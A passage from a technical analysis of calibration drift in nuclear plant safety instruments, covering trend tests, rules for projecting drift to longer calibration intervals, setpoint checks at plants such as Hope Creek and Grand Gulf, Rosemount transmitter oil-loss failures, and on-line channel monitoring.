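Suppose also that the instruments drift steadily by 0.5 percent every 18 months, or 0.028 percent a month. Average drift would then rise from 0.5 percent at 18 months to 0.83 percent at 30. But the true slope is only about a third of the standard error of its estimate, so a test at the 5 percent level would detect it about 6 percent of the time, compared with a 5 percent false alarm rate if there were no drift. If the 40 intervals were spread evenly between 6 and 30 months, the test would detect the trend about two-thirds of the time.

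Growing scatter is also hard to detect. If the plant has 35 values at 18 months and 5 at 24 months, the standard deviation of the 5 must be at least 1.63 times that of the 35 for the difference to be significant. Scatter that grew in proportion to time would increase by a factor of only 1.33, and the test would detect that increase less than a quarter of the time.

In both cases the engineer would probably report that the data show no time dependence. Reporting how much growth the data rule out would be more useful. In the first example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope extends 0.16 percent a month either side of the estimate. Over the twelve months from 18 to 30, that adds up to 1.9 percent of span either way, nearly four times the standard deviation of the drift. A plant with records like these has learned almost nothing about growth. Without other evidence it should assume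 that drift grows, as AmerGen sometimes did at Clinton. Southern Nuclear Operating Company likewise made conservative assumptions when it extrapolated drift at Hatch to the longer interval.

### Combining successive intervals

Plants can get drift data for some longer intervals from their existing records. If a technician tests an instrument without adjusting it, the next as-found value also measures the drift since the calibration before that test. Two successive 18-month intervals with no adjustment between them give one drift value for 36 months, which is longer than the 30 months the plant has to justify.

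FENOC merged intervals only when a test came too soon after the previous one, but its records allow much more. Technicians returned all four high-flux channels to the normal setting between April and June 2004 and did not adjust any of them again before the records end. The net changes over that period are as follows:

| Channel | Days | Intervals combined | Net drift (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 929 | 11 | −0.004 |
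| 2 | 925 | 11 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 1,008 | 11 | −0.006 |
| 4 | 932 | 10 | −0.010 |

Combining consecutive intervals gives four drift values spanning 30 months or more for a trip that technicians tested about every three months. Their root mean square is 0.0062 V, compared with 0.0028 V for the 43 single intervals that make them up. If the single-interval drift were only reading error, the combined values should also be about 0.0028 V, because the errors at the intermediate tests cancel out. Random wandering would give about 0.009 V, and steady creep at a different rate in each channel would give about 0.030 V.

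The observed figure lies between the values expected from pure reading error and from random wandering, and well below the value expected from steady creep. The four channels' results fit poorly with the conclusion that drift at Davis-Besse does not depend on time, but four values are too few to settle much, and most of the change in channel 4 happened in its last interval. All four channels also moved downwards, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if up and down were equally likely.

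Combined values are not independent if their intervals overlap. With four tests in a row, an engineer can calculate the drift from the first to the third and from the second to the fourth. Both values include the drift between the second and third tests. If drift in each interval is independent and equally variable, the two values have a correlation of 0.5. An engineer who treats them as independent will make the tolerance factor too small and overstate the confidence of the trend tests. The same happens if the analysis includes both the combined values and the single-interval values they came from.

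Intervals that don't overlap avoid most of this problem, but there are fewer of them. Ten 18-month intervals make only five 36-month intervals. Neighbouring values still share one reading if the technician made no adjustment, which makes them slightly negatively correlated.

Long unadjusted runs also come disproportionately from steadier instruments and periods of less drift, because technicians tend to leave an instrument alone when they find it close to its setting. This selection effect matters less at Davis-Besse from 2004 onwards, because all four channels went unadjusted. Elsewhere, an engineer can add up successive drift values across adjustments, provided that adjusting an instrument does not change how it drifts afterwards.

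### How Davis-Besse scaled drift for time

FENOC wanted a drift limit for 92 days, but many of its intervals were shorter. It scaled those values up in proportion to time:

$$D_{92} = D \times \frac{92}{\text{days in the interval}}$$

Scaling drift to 92 days makes little difference for most intervals, because an 84-day value rises by less than a tenth. The effect is much larger for very short intervals. On 19 December 2000, technicians left channel 4 at 8.372 V. Thirty days later it tripped at 8.375 V, a drift of 0.003 V. Multiplying that by 92/30 gives 0.0092 V.

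The calculation assumes that the channel would have kept rising at the same rate for another 62 days, but it rose more slowly. A technician reset it to 8.369 V in January, and at the next test, 54 days later, it tripped at 8.370 V. Over the two intervals, 84 days in total, it drifted by 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004 V. If FENOC had added the intervals together before scaling, it would have entered 0.0044 V, less than half the figure it used.

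Scaling in proportion to time is correct for steady creep. For random wandering, the factor should be the square root of 92/30, or 1.75, which would turn 0.003 V into 0.0053 V. Reading error should not be scaled. The voltmeter errors at two tests combine to about 0.0011 V, and multiplying by 92/30 turns this into 0.0034 V of apparent drift. Because the test records give the trip voltage only to the nearest 0.001 V, the smallest change they can show over 30 days is 0.001 V, which becomes 0.003 V after the same scaling.

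FENOC's adjustments are conservative for the setpoint. FENOC enlarged the drift from short intervals but did not reduce the drift from intervals longer than 92 days, so it used its drift value of −0.012 V over 168 days unchanged. These choices raised the standard deviation of the high-flux values by 11 percent, from 0.00375 V to 0.00416 V. The drawback, as with any overestimate of drift, is a wider as-found tolerance.

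The scaling does more harm to the test for time dependence. The title of the plot that FENOC judged by eye includes the words "Normalized Data", so it appears to show the values after scaling. This is what scaling does to the standard deviation in each bin:

| Interval (days) | Before scaling (V) | After scaling (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 75 | 0.0024 | 0.0040 |
| 81 to 95 | 0.0039 | 0.0042 |
| 101 to 169 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |

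Before scaling, the short intervals have noticeably less scatter than the others, which is weak evidence that drift grows with time. After scaling, the difference disappears. If drift did grow in proportion to time up to 92 days, scaling would remove that growth from the plot and leave a level band of points.

The calculation is also inconsistent. Its method section models drift as "a linear function of time" and describes this as reasonable and conservative, but its appendix finds no time dependence. The inconsistency mattered little at Davis-Besse, because FENOC was not asking for a longer interval and its drift allowance already included an extra 25 percent for late tests. But if a plant used the same method to move from 18 months to 24, the scaling could hide growth in the plant's own drift records. The plot could then look flat, and the plant could apply its 18-month drift limit unchanged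 at 30 months.

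## Projecting drift to a longer interval and checking the setpoint

To move to a 24-month interval, a plant has to estimate instrument drift over 30 months, usually from records that cover about 18 months. Engineers multiply the 18-month drift limit by a factor that depends on how they think the instruments drift between calibrations. The choice of factor can determine whether the old setpoint still works.

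### Three ways for drift to grow

For random drift, the usual rules all have the form

$$D_{30} = D_{18}\left(\frac{30}{18}\right)^{p}$$

where $D_{18}$ is the limit from the records and $p$ is 0, ½ or 1.

| Rule | p | Factor | Physical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | 1.00 | Readings scatter, but the instrument doesn't move over time |
| Square root of time | ½ | 1.29 | The instrument moves in small, independent steps, up or down |
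| Proportional to time | 1 | 1.67 | Each instrument keeps moving at its own steady rate |

Drift plausibly does not grow over time in a pressure switch whose trip point varies slightly with each operation because of friction, since waiting another year would not increase that variation. Transmitters are harder to judge. In a 30-month test at room temperature, Rosemount found that some of the transmitters it makes were within the same combined limit for accuracy and drift at both 18 and 30 months. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out growth. The limit allowed 0.2 percent for drift, so a transmitter that drifted in proportion to time, by 0.1 percent in 18 months and 0.17 percent in 30, would have passed both checks.

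The square-root rule treats each month's drift as a new random step. Extending the interval from 18 to 30 months therefore multiplies the variance by 1.67 and the standard deviation by 1.29. This works only if the steps are independent. If the interval doubles and the drifts in its two halves have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation grows by 73 percent, rather than the 41 percent the rule predicts.

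The proportional rule suits a component that ages steadily. It is the most cautious of the three rules, but drift can grow faster than in proportion to time. If wear accelerates after two years, records from 18-month intervals will not show it.

Engineers usually project a bias in proportion to time, because an average shift in one direction suggests steady creep.

Real calibration records mix these behaviours. Indiana Michigan Power's *License Amendment Request* (2004) includes the drift analysis guide for the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, which warns that other errors in the readings may mask true time-dependent drift. According to the guide, this hidden drift could be negligible in the total. Even if that is true at 18 months, it may not be at 30 months.

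Suppose an 18-month limit of 0.50 percent of span combines 0.40 percent reading error and 0.30 percent real drift by the square-root-of-squares rule. If the drift is steady, it grows to 0.50 percent at 30 months while the reading error stays at 0.40, for a combined 0.64 percent. Applying the square-root-of-time rule to the whole 0.50 gives almost the same answer, 0.645. The square-root-of-time rule therefore gives some protection against steady drift, because it also enlarges reading errors that do not grow. This protection disappears if nearly all of the 0.50 is steady drift.

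### Which rule follows which test result

Plant standards differ in detail, but those that follow the EPRI guideline commonly link the rule to the tests for time dependence in this way:

| Result of the tests | Projection |
|---|---|
| Scatter clearly grows with the interval | Proportional |
| No clear trend, or too few different intervals to tell | Square root |
| Good evidence from long intervals that scatter does not grow | No growth |
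| Average drift clearly differs from zero | Add a bias, projected in proportion to time |
| Chance could explain the average drift | No bias |

For the last two rows, Cook's guide has a table of the largest average that engineers may treat as unbiased.

Most plants use the square-root rule because their calibration intervals are too similar for the tests to find a trend. This is a weak reason, since tests on such records would usually miss proportional growth if it existed. Engineers who have a physical reason to expect steady drift should use the proportional rule even when the tests find no trend.

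Castrup fits curves to drift, so his method doesn't need a fixed rule. It also gives the uncertainty of the projected value, and the user picks the interval at which this uncertainty reaches the maximum allowed. This works better for measuring equipment with a varied calibration history, since the data determine the growth, but it is of little use to a plant whose intervals are nearly all the same.

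Engineers also have to decide which drift figure to project when an instrument has several calibration points. Cook's guide generally uses the worst point, defined as the one with the largest sum of the average drift (ignoring its sign) and twice the standard deviation. But the worst point at 18 months may not be the worst at 30. In an invented example, point A has no average drift and a standard deviation of 0.26 percent, so its sum is 0.52 percent. Point B has an average drift of 0.10 percent and a standard deviation of 0.20 percent, so its sum is 0.50 percent. If the standard deviation grows with the square root of time and the average grows in proportion to time, the sums at 30 months are 0.67 percent for A and 0.68 percent for B. It would be safer to project every point and then choose the worst.

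### A worked extension

In this invented example, a group of transmitters has a random drift limit of 0.50 percent of span over 18 months and a bias of 0.06 percent in the unsafe direction. The setpoint calculation allows 0.75 percent for drift. The plant's operators want to calibrate every 24 months, with a maximum permitted gap of 30 months between calibrations.

| Rule | Random drift plus bias at 24 months (%) | Random drift plus bias at 30 months (%) | Within 0.75% at 30 months? |
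|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 | 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 | Yes |
| Square root | 0.577 + 0.08 = 0.657 | 0.645 + 0.10 = 0.745 | Just |
| Proportional | 0.667 + 0.08 = 0.747 | 0.833 + 0.10 = 0.933 | No |

The setpoint passes under all three rules at 24 months, so an engineer who projected drift to the nominal interval and forgot the 25 percent allowance would see no problem. At 30 months, which includes the allowance, the result depends on the rule. Every row uses the same records, which may not be enough to determine which rule is right.

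The pass under the square-root rule is also fragile. If the intervals in the records averaged 17 months instead of 18, the same starting figures would give 0.664 + 0.106 = 0.770 percent, and the transmitters would fail. An engineer should therefore use the actual average interval, not the nominal one.

The calculation can also be reversed to find when drift reaches 0.75 percent. This takes 30.3 months under the square-root rule and 24.1 months under the proportional rule. Because the 24.1 months must include the 25 percent allowance, they correspond to a nominal interval of only 19 months.

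### From the drift figure to the setpoint

At Cook, engineers revise a setpoint calculation only if the new drift figure is larger than the one it already uses. Otherwise, they document that the existing calculation is conservative.

If the new figure is larger, its effect depends on how the plant combines errors. Entergy's *License Amendment Request for Revision of Technical Specification Allowable Value* (2012) sets out the steps for Grand Gulf:

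1. Combine the errors from the instruments, their calibration and the measurement of the process by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Combine the device's drift with any drift caused by temperature and radiation in the same way.
3. Add the two results directly, along with any bias.
4. Set the allowable value away from the analytical limit by the result of step 1, and the trip setpoint by the total from step 3.

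The calculated allowable value and the calculated setpoint therefore differ only by drift and bias. Because Grand Gulf adds drift directly, any increase in drift moves the calculated setpoint by the same amount.

Other plants put drift under the same square root as the other errors, which reduces the effect of extra drift on the setpoint. Suppose the other errors in the worked example come to 1.0 percent of span. With the old drift allowance of 0.75 percent, the total is 1.25 percent. With the proportional projection, it is $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.833^2} + 0.10 \approx 1.40$ percent. The drift exceeds its allowance by 0.18 percent of span, but the setpoint needs to be only 0.15 percent of span farther from the limit, or 1.2 psi on a pressure channel with a span of 800 psi.

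### When the drift does not fit

The easiest remedy is to use spare margin. If the plant had put its setpoint 1.5 percent from the limit when the calculation required only 1.25 percent, the setpoint would still meet the new requirement of 1.40 percent. The plant would update the drift figure and the as-found tolerance but keep the setpoint.

Grand Gulf has this kind of margin on a trip that shuts off steam to a turbine-driven cooling pump when steam pressure falls too low. Entergy calculated an allowable value of 56.21 psig and a setpoint of 56.73 psig, and the 0.52 psi difference accounts for drift and bias. The actual setpoint is 60 psig, which is more cautious because the trip acts sooner as pressure falls. Even if drift and bias tripled, the calculated setpoint would rise only to about 57.8 psig.

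The setpoint was adequate, but the licence limit of 53 psig was too low. A technician who found the trip at 55 psig would have passed it, although the new calculation required at least 56.21 psig. Entergy kept the setpoint and asked to raise the limit to 57 psig. It did so because the calculation's method and assumptions had changed, not because of a longer interval, but a plant that projects drift over a longer interval should likewise check the limit as well as the setpoint.

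A plant without spare margin can ask to change its setpoint or allowable value. Indiana Michigan Power proposed new allowable values at Cook where the longer intervals required them. Some settings can change only slightly, though. The NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant, Unit No. 2* (2018), which approved 24-month intervals at a plant in South Carolina, lists two low-voltage trips. One must operate at 328 V, plus or minus 10 percent, and the other at 430 V, plus or minus 4 V. A 5 V shift would be unimportant for the first trip but would put the second outside its limit.

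A plant can also keep the setpoint and redo the safety analysis assuming a later trip. This helps only if the existing accident calculation leaves margin to a safety limit. It may take a lot of work, because several accident analyses can rely on the same trip.

Another option is to replace the instrument. At Robinson, the NRC made replacing certain pressure switches part of implementing the approval, presumably because the old ones could not support the longer interval. A new model may drift less, but it has no calibration history at the plant, so the plant has to rely on the manufacturer's drift figure until it has collected enough records of its own.

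Hope Creek's safety relief valves, which open to release steam when the reactor pressure gets too high, show how long that can take. Corrosion tended to make the original valves stick, and tests found opening pressures above the licence limit. PSEG replaced them all between spring 2018 and spring 2021. According to the NRC, by summer 2023 the plant had tested 17 pilot assemblies, the parts that determine the opening pressure, after various periods in service. Sixteen were within 3 percent of their setpoint. The other had drifted beyond that limit after three years, but in the safe direction, so it would have opened early.

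That is a clear improvement on the old valves, but 17 tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if a quarter of such assemblies drifted out of tolerance, the chance of finding no more than one in 17 would be about 5 percent. The NRC's staff accepted the longer interval, and PSEG is still tracking the results.

If nothing else works, the plant can keep the old interval for that instrument and calibrate it while the reactor is running or during an extra outage. It could also request a 24-month interval without the 25 percent allowance. In the worked example, the instrument would pass even under the proportional rule, at 0.747 percent, but any delay to the refuelling outage would become a licensing problem.

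Sometimes a plant shortens an interval. In a request to extend many calibration intervals to 24 months, Indiana Michigan Power also proposed to calibrate the undervoltage trip for Cook's reactor coolant pumps every 184 days instead of every 18 months.

### Instruments used for safe shutdown

Where a shutdown instrument has no trip setpoint, engineers have to compare its projected drift with the accuracy that the operators need.

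For example, suppose that operators must start cooling a pool of water before it reaches 60 °C, and that their procedure has them act when the indicator shows 55 °C. This leaves 5 °C for error. If the indicator has a span of 150 °C and its total error at 30 months is 2.5 percent of span, it could read 3.75 °C low, and the procedure still works. At 4 percent it could read 6 °C low, so operators who followed the procedure might start too late. The plant would have to lower the action point to 54 °C or less, or find a more accurate indicator. (The figures are invented.)

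Only drift that delays the trip threatens the safety limit for a trip on high pressure, but errors in both directions may matter for an indicator. If operators have to keep a water level within a band, a reading that is too high could lead them to add too little water, and one that is too low could lead them to add too much.

PSEG included the shutdown instruments in its drift evaluation for Hope Creek. Where the longer interval required it, the company changed the calibration information in its setpoint and uncertainty calculations, and it planned to add the changes to the test procedures before the first 24-month cycle. Robinson also moved to 24-month calibrations for the instruments on its remote shutdown system, which operators can use from outside the control room. The test of that system's control circuits and transfer switches stayed at 18 months, as did the test of the indicator that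 shows whether the reactor trip breakers are open. Neither test is a calibration, so drift does not explain why they stayed at 18 months.

### Hope Creek's results

The calibration part of the NRC's Hope Creek evaluation covers about 85 trip, alarm and monitoring functions whose calibration interval went from 18 to 24 months. PSEG projected their drift to 30 months and compared it with the allowances in its setpoint calculations. PSEG had to change some drift figures in those calculations, but it did not have to change any setpoint or allowable value in the licence or revise any safety analysis.

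PSEG explained that "many of the instruments" had enough margin between setpoint and allowable value to absorb the projected drift. The evaluation omits the drift figures and the number that changed, so a reader cannot tell whether the instruments passed easily or only narrowly, like the transmitters in the worked example. The staff accepted PSEG's response to each of the seven actions and, in their account of the calibrations, reported no dispute over a particular drift value. They did ask which more frequent tests would catch problems with the emergency diesel generators, but that question was about tests other than calibrations.

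The staff's written reasons for each function are mostly about past failures. Nine functions had failures on record, and three of those share a single event, in which a neutron monitor's reading rose from about 1 percent power to about 6 percent over three or four days while reactor power stayed the same. Technicians found an overheated circuit board with damaged resistors. No projection rule would have predicted this, because the rules describe gradual movement over months and the monitor failed within days.

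A radiation monitor on one of the plant's vents is harder to classify. In a test with two radioactive sources, it read 135 where the acceptable range was 156 to 232, and 2,060 where the range was 2,460 to 3,680. Both readings were about 30 percent below the middle of their ranges, which suggests that the whole channel had lost sensitivity. The loss could have happened suddenly or over many months. PSEG replaced the bad parts and classified the failure as unique and unrelated to time, and the staff agreed. The earlier as-found readings would be better evidence, because a slow decline would probably have appeared in them.

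Another radiation monitoring function, on a cooling system, had five failures. PSEG said that none of them would have prevented the equipment from performing its safety function, and the staff also accepted this. But five failures in one function are still a good reason to look at its drift separately.

### From 36 to 48 months

Hope Creek also extended the intervals for four calibrations from 36 months to 48. They cover the loss-of-voltage trip on the emergency electrical buses, a trip on high water level in the reactor, and reactor pressure, which counts twice because it appears in two lists of monitoring instruments. The 25 percent allowance can stretch 48 months to 60, so PSEG had to project drift to 60 months.

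The ratio of 60 to 36 is the same as 30 to 18, so the projection factors are again 1.29 and 1.67. But the projection now reaches 24 months past the usual interval instead of 12, which gives any accelerating wear twice as long to develop.

PSEG also had less data for the 36-month instruments. As with its other tests, it reviewed only two operating cycles of records. Its method requires at least 30 calibrations in a group before engineers can use the normal statistics. With two calibrations each, a group would need 15 instruments. For smaller groups, engineers have to use the manufacturer's figures.

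Older records from 18-month intervals could fill the gap, but the projection would then be much longer, from 18 months to 60. The square-root factor for that projection is 1.83, and the proportional factor is 3.33. The transmitters in the worked example would fail under either rule, with projected drift of 1.11 or 1.87 percent against an allowance of 0.75 percent.

The staff approved all four extensions, mainly because the records contained no failures of these functions. They also noted that PSEG had used the EPRI method, although elsewhere they say their 1997 acceptance of that method covered intervals of up to 30 months. The staff do not say in the evaluation which projection rule PSEG used for the 60-month figures. For one of the two reactor pressure entries, the quoted justification still refers to "a 24-month testing frequency". This is probably a copying error, but it suggests that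 PSEG reused its standard wording for an extension that needed its own justification.

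## Monitoring after the extension, and drift that the records miss

Action 7 of the 1991 letter calls for a plant that has lengthened its calibration intervals to check the new results against its drift projection. Grand Gulf does this under the 2013 standard by Bryant. The programme covers the instruments behind 47 setpoint calculations and those of a new neutron monitoring system. It leaves out the instruments behind four other calculations, which have no setpoint, so it will not show whether the engineers' drift projections for those instruments hold.

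### The checks after each calibration

On the day of the calibration, the technician compares each as-found value with the as-found tolerance. If a value is outside the tolerance, the technician also checks it against the allowable value. If it is beyond that limit too, the plant takes the action its technical specifications require and files a condition report, its internal record of a problem. If it is within the limit, an engineer evaluates the instrument. The plant repairs or replaces any instrument that the technician cannot bring back within its as-left tolerance.

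Engineers then enter the readings in a database within six months after the refuelling outage. The software calculates the drift at every calibration point, and the engineers compare each value with the analyzed drift, the 30-month limit from the plant's drift calculation. If any value exceeds this limit, they file a condition report.

An instrument can pass the first check, on its as-found reading, and fail the second, on its drift since the last calibration. Suppose a channel should trip at 100.0, with an as-found tolerance of 0.7 either side and an analyzed drift of 0.6. If a technician leaves it at 99.8 and the next one finds it at 100.5, the reading is within tolerance, but the channel has drifted by 0.7, which is more than the analyzed drift. The weakness of the second check is that the instrument may have been back in service for six months before anyone calculates its drift.

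One value above the analyzed drift does not prove a fault, because even a group of healthy instruments will occasionally exceed a 95/95 limit. Engineers therefore check the instrument's history for signs of decline before scheduling a replacement.

The standard has a firmer rule for readings outside the as-found tolerance. After a first failure, the plant inspects the instrument and, if it needs no maintenance, returns it to service. After two failures in the last five calibrations, the plant treats it as malfunctioning and considers replacing it. A healthy instrument with a 5 percent chance of failing each calibration would fail at least two in five only 2.3 percent of the time, so the rule should cause few needless replacements. But the rule is slow, because an instrument that starts to go wrong just after a calibration will not fail a second time until about four years later.

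### One instrument, one application or a whole model

Before blaming a single instrument, the engineer rules out copying errors, faulty test equipment and the other known causes of a bad record. She then looks up the last five calibrations of every instrument in the same drift calculation. Which instruments have failed, and where they are, points to different causes:

| What the records show | Likely cause | Response |
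|---|---|---|
| One instrument fails repeatedly, or drifts in one direction more than predicted | The instrument is wearing out | Consider replacing it |
| Most instruments measuring one quantity fail | The tolerance or drift figure is too tight for this use, the instrument is unsuitable, or scaling or test equipment has changed | Find the cause, and give the application its own drift calculation if it needs one |
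| Most instruments of one model miss the as-left tolerance | The tolerance is too tight, or the model is unsuitable | Widen the tolerance if possible, or change the model |
| Most instruments of one model miss the as-found tolerance | The drift projection used inadequate data, or the model is not performing as expected | Check for changed conditions, then consider a shorter interval or a larger drift figure |

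In an invented example, a plant has twelve transmitters of the same model, and four of them measure pressure in the drywell, the space around the reactor vessel. Three transmitters fail in the same outage, and all three measure drywell pressure. If failures were random, all three would be in that group less than 2 percent of the time. The engineer should look first for something the drywell transmitters share, such as a new test gauge. Three failures spread over several applications would cast more doubt on the model.

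Bryant warns that when an instrument model that used to pass its calibrations starts to fail them, this may indicate a common-mode failure, in which many instruments fail from the same cause. But another remedy in the standard is to add the new records to the drift calculation and derive a larger limit, which could let a deteriorating model keep passing its tests.

### The review after each outage

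Within nine months after an outage, design engineers review the records of each group as a whole. They run the outlier test and look for any instrument or application with several outliers. They also check that someone has filed a condition report for every new value above the analyzed drift.

Next the engineers compare the group's average with the bias in the drift calculation. Grand Gulf lists a bias for only two groups. One is a large group of Rosemount differential-pressure transmitters, which has a bias of −0.0443 percent of span and a random drift of ±1.218 percent. For a group with no listed bias, the engineers judge whether the average seems significant next to the standard deviation. This is the wrong comparison for a large group, whose average should be compared with its standard error. For example, if 64 values have an average of 0.15 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5 percent,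 the average is 2.4 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance.

The average also covers all the calibrations in the database, old and new. If a transmitter has ten drift values from 18-month intervals that average zero and then drifts by 0.5 percent over its first 24-month interval, its average rises only to 0.045 percent. The engineers partly make up for this by checking a plot to see whether the values from the longest intervals have shifted in one direction. This check would not detect a wider scatter in both directions.

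Last, they check the shape of the distribution and accept it if it looks normal or is more concentrated in the centre than a normal distribution. The drift values at Davis-Besse had a sharp central peak and heavy tails, so an engineer who looked only at the peak would have accepted them.

If any of these checks raises doubts, the engineers re-evaluate the group and revise its drift calculation. They could test the projection more directly by calculating the average and standard deviation of drift separately for the new, longer intervals.

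### Oil loss in Rosemount transmitters

Drift limits from past calibrations are based on instruments that aged normally. In the late 1980s, a common make of transmitter began to fail in a way that was hard to predict from earlier records.

According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-42* (1989), five Rosemount differential-pressure transmitters malfunctioned at Millstone Unit 3 during 1986 and 1987. (The NRC's later bulletin dates the failures to between March and October 1987.) All five were the same model, with related serial numbers. Operators saw their signals move away from the redundant channels' signals and noticed that the normal fluctuations, or noise, had become smaller. Technicians could not recalibrate the transmitters, so the plant's owner sent them back to Rosemount. Rosemount took them apart and found that oil had leaked from the sealed sensing module, but said the failures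 seemed random and did not indicate a general problem.

The silicone oil carries the pressure to the sensing element. The NRC's *Bulletin No. 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) traces the leaks to a glass-to-metal seal inside the sensor. When the seal failed, the oil escaped very slowly and the transmitter's performance gradually got worse. Rosemount attributed many of the failures to stainless-steel O-rings, which increased the stress on the module. Inspectors could not see a leak without destroying the module, because it is sealed.

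By March 1990, Rosemount had confirmed about 91 such failures, according to the NRC's *Bulletin No. 90-01* (1990). It confirmed about 50 more by December 1992. The failures were clearly not random, but an individual plant would have had trouble seeing this. Suppose a fault affects 2 percent of a model's units and each plant has 30 units. About seven plants in eight would see one failure or none, and engineers who saw one would reasonably conclude that they had a single bad instrument. A database like Grand Gulf's covers only one plant. The connection between the failures became much clearer after an industry group surveyed every plant in 1990 and collected the failures in one place.

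### What a leak looks like at calibration

Sustained drift was the earliest sign of a leak in normal operation. The NRC's 1989 notice gives the rate as about a quarter of a percent or more a month, in either direction. Technicians at Millstone found shifts of more than 1 percent since the previous calibration. Some transmitters also responded slowly to the test pressure or could not respond over their whole range.

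If a drift of 0.25 percent a month is measured as percent of span, it would exceed Grand Gulf's ±1.218 percent limit for similar transmitters in about five months. A plant that calibrated every 24 months might then have a transmitter outside its limit for most of the interval. If the leak began four months before a calibration, the technician would find a shift of 1 percent, which is within the limit, and reset the transmitter. It could then drift another 6 percent before the next calibration, unless it failed completely first.

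An engineer has a better chance of spotting the leak by adding up successive drift values, as in the combined intervals from Davis-Besse, because a leaking transmitter may keep drifting in the same direction while a healthy one's shifts partly cancel out. In 1990, the NRC asked plants to review past records for this kind of symptom and suggested using the three most recent calibrations of each transmitter. But three calibrations 18 months apart give only two drift values, and some transmitters failed without any sign operators could detect.

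Data screening can also remove evidence of drift. The Millstone transmitters could not be calibrated, so Grand Gulf's later rules would have excluded their last as-found values from the drift analysis.

The usual projection rules would not have helped either, because the time to failure cannot be worked out from the drift of a transmitter whose seal is still intact. Northeast Nuclear Energy, which ran Millstone, told the NRC that it expected failures only after 12 to 18 months of operation. Rosemount first put the time to failure at about 36 months or less, and later found that it depended on pressure, so a transmitter at low pressure might take longer to fail.

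### Why redundant transmitters were at risk together

Redundant transmitters are usually similar in model, age and pressure, so if that combination causes leaks, several may start to fail around the same time. Operators and routine tests usually catch electronic faults quickly, but undetected failures are especially dangerous because they can accumulate.

Suppose four transmitters feed a trip that needs any two of them to work, and each is failed without anyone noticing 5 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, three or more transmitters will be failed at once about 0.05 percent of the time. If a tenth of each transmitter's failed time comes from a cause that disables all four at once, the figure rises to about 0.5 percent. The records of any one transmitter would look the same in both cases.

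### What the NRC asked plants to do

In the 1990 bulletin, the NRC asked plants to identify three types of Rosemount transmitter made before July 11, 1989. Rosemount had identified production lots with many failures, and plants were to replace transmitters from those lots in the systems that shut down the reactor or start its emergency equipment. Plants were to monitor the rest for sustained drift, slow response and changes in noise.

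Rosemount had also proposed choosing transmitters for monitoring by the product of their pressure and time in service, in psi-months. A transmitter at 2,000 psi reaches 60,000 psi-months after 30 months, and one at 1,000 psi takes 60 months. In 1990 the NRC did not think Rosemount had enough evidence for this method, but it accepted it in 1992, after the industry survey had shown that high pressure was the main factor. Transmitters that had not yet reached 60,000 psi-months failed at a higher rate than those that had, probably because most of the weak seals failed early. The production lot mattered less, and many of the failures were in lots that Rosemount had not named.

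The 1992 supplement asked plants to replace the affected transmitters or monitor them at intervals that depended mainly on pressure:

| Normal operating pressure | Transmitters in reactor trip and emergency systems | Other safety-related transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,500 psi | Every month | Every three months |
| Above 500 and up to 1,500 psi, below the psi-month threshold | Every month in boiling-water reactors, at least every 24 months in pressurized-water reactors | At least every 24 months |
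| Above 500 and up to 1,500 psi, threshold reached | Optional | Optional |
| 500 psi or less | Optional | Optional |

The threshold was 60,000 or 130,000 psi-months, depending on the transmitter's range. Plants could justify longer intervals in some cases, including for high-pressure transmitters that had reached the threshold. "Optional" meant a plant could drop the extra monitoring if it was still confident of detecting a leak. The actions were requests, but plants had to reply under oath and explain any they did not take.

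The NRC warned in the supplement that the normal calibration interval might be too long to detect a leak with confidence. Its 1991 letter, published twenty months earlier, had given guidance on 24-month intervals. The two are compatible because the letter deals with gradual drift and the supplement with a particular defect, but a plant that followed only the letter could have missed the defect.

The remedy seems to have worked. By December 1992, the NRC knew of only one oil-loss failure in a transmitter made after July 11, 1989, by which time Rosemount had improved its manufacturing and testing. The NRC's *Issue 176* reports that failures decreased significantly after the supplement, and the agency closed the matter without new requirements.

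### Comparing channels while the reactor runs

Millstone's operators noticed the leaking transmitters because their readings no longer matched those of the redundant channels. On-line monitoring makes this comparison routine. A computer estimates the true pressure, level or flow from several channels and tracks how far each one deviates from the estimate. If a deviation exceeds its limit, the plant schedules a calibration.

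The estimate can be a simple average, but a drifting channel pulls the average towards itself. Hashemian (2006), in *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments*, describes a weighted version called parity-space averaging, which British Energy chose for its Sizewell B plant in Suffolk:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i W_i x_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the reading of channel $i$, and $W_i$ is the number of other channels whose readings are within a set allowance of $x_i$. In Hashemian's example, three pressure readings are 76.6, 76.3 and 76.1 bar, and the allowance is 0.2 bar. The first reading agrees with neither of the others, so its weight is 0. The other two agree with each other, so each has a weight of 1. The estimate is therefore 76.2 bar, and the first channel deviates by +0.4 bar. A simple average would give 76.33 bar. The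 first channel would then seem to deviate by only +0.27 bar, and the third, which may be accurate, would seem to read 0.23 bar too low.

A reactor at steady power keeps most pressures near one value, so engineers check the rest of an instrument's range with readings from startup and shutdown, when pressures and levels pass through more of that range. This does not work for every instrument. Hashemian's 1995 report for the NRC, *On-Line Testing of Calibration of Process Instrumentation Channels in Nuclear Power Plants*, gives the example of an emergency coolant flow that is normally off the scale during operation. Technicians have to keep calibrating such instruments by hand.

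### The Sizewell B trial

Sizewell B suits the method unusually well because it has two independent protection systems, each with its own sensors, and typically four to eight sensors for each measurement. Its reactor protection system has about 500 transmitters, compared with about 100 at a typical plant of its type.

British Energy reviewed the plant's calibration history in 2001 and found that almost all the transmitters stayed in calibration for much longer than one 18-month cycle. Typically, less than about 5 percent drifted out of tolerance in a cycle. Technicians' mistakes during an outage affected about the same proportion, and the plant had to recalibrate those transmitters within a couple of months. If these figures are right, routine calibration was introducing errors about as often as it was correcting them. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists several ways calibration can introduce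 errors, including pressure surges, trapped air and valves left in the wrong position.

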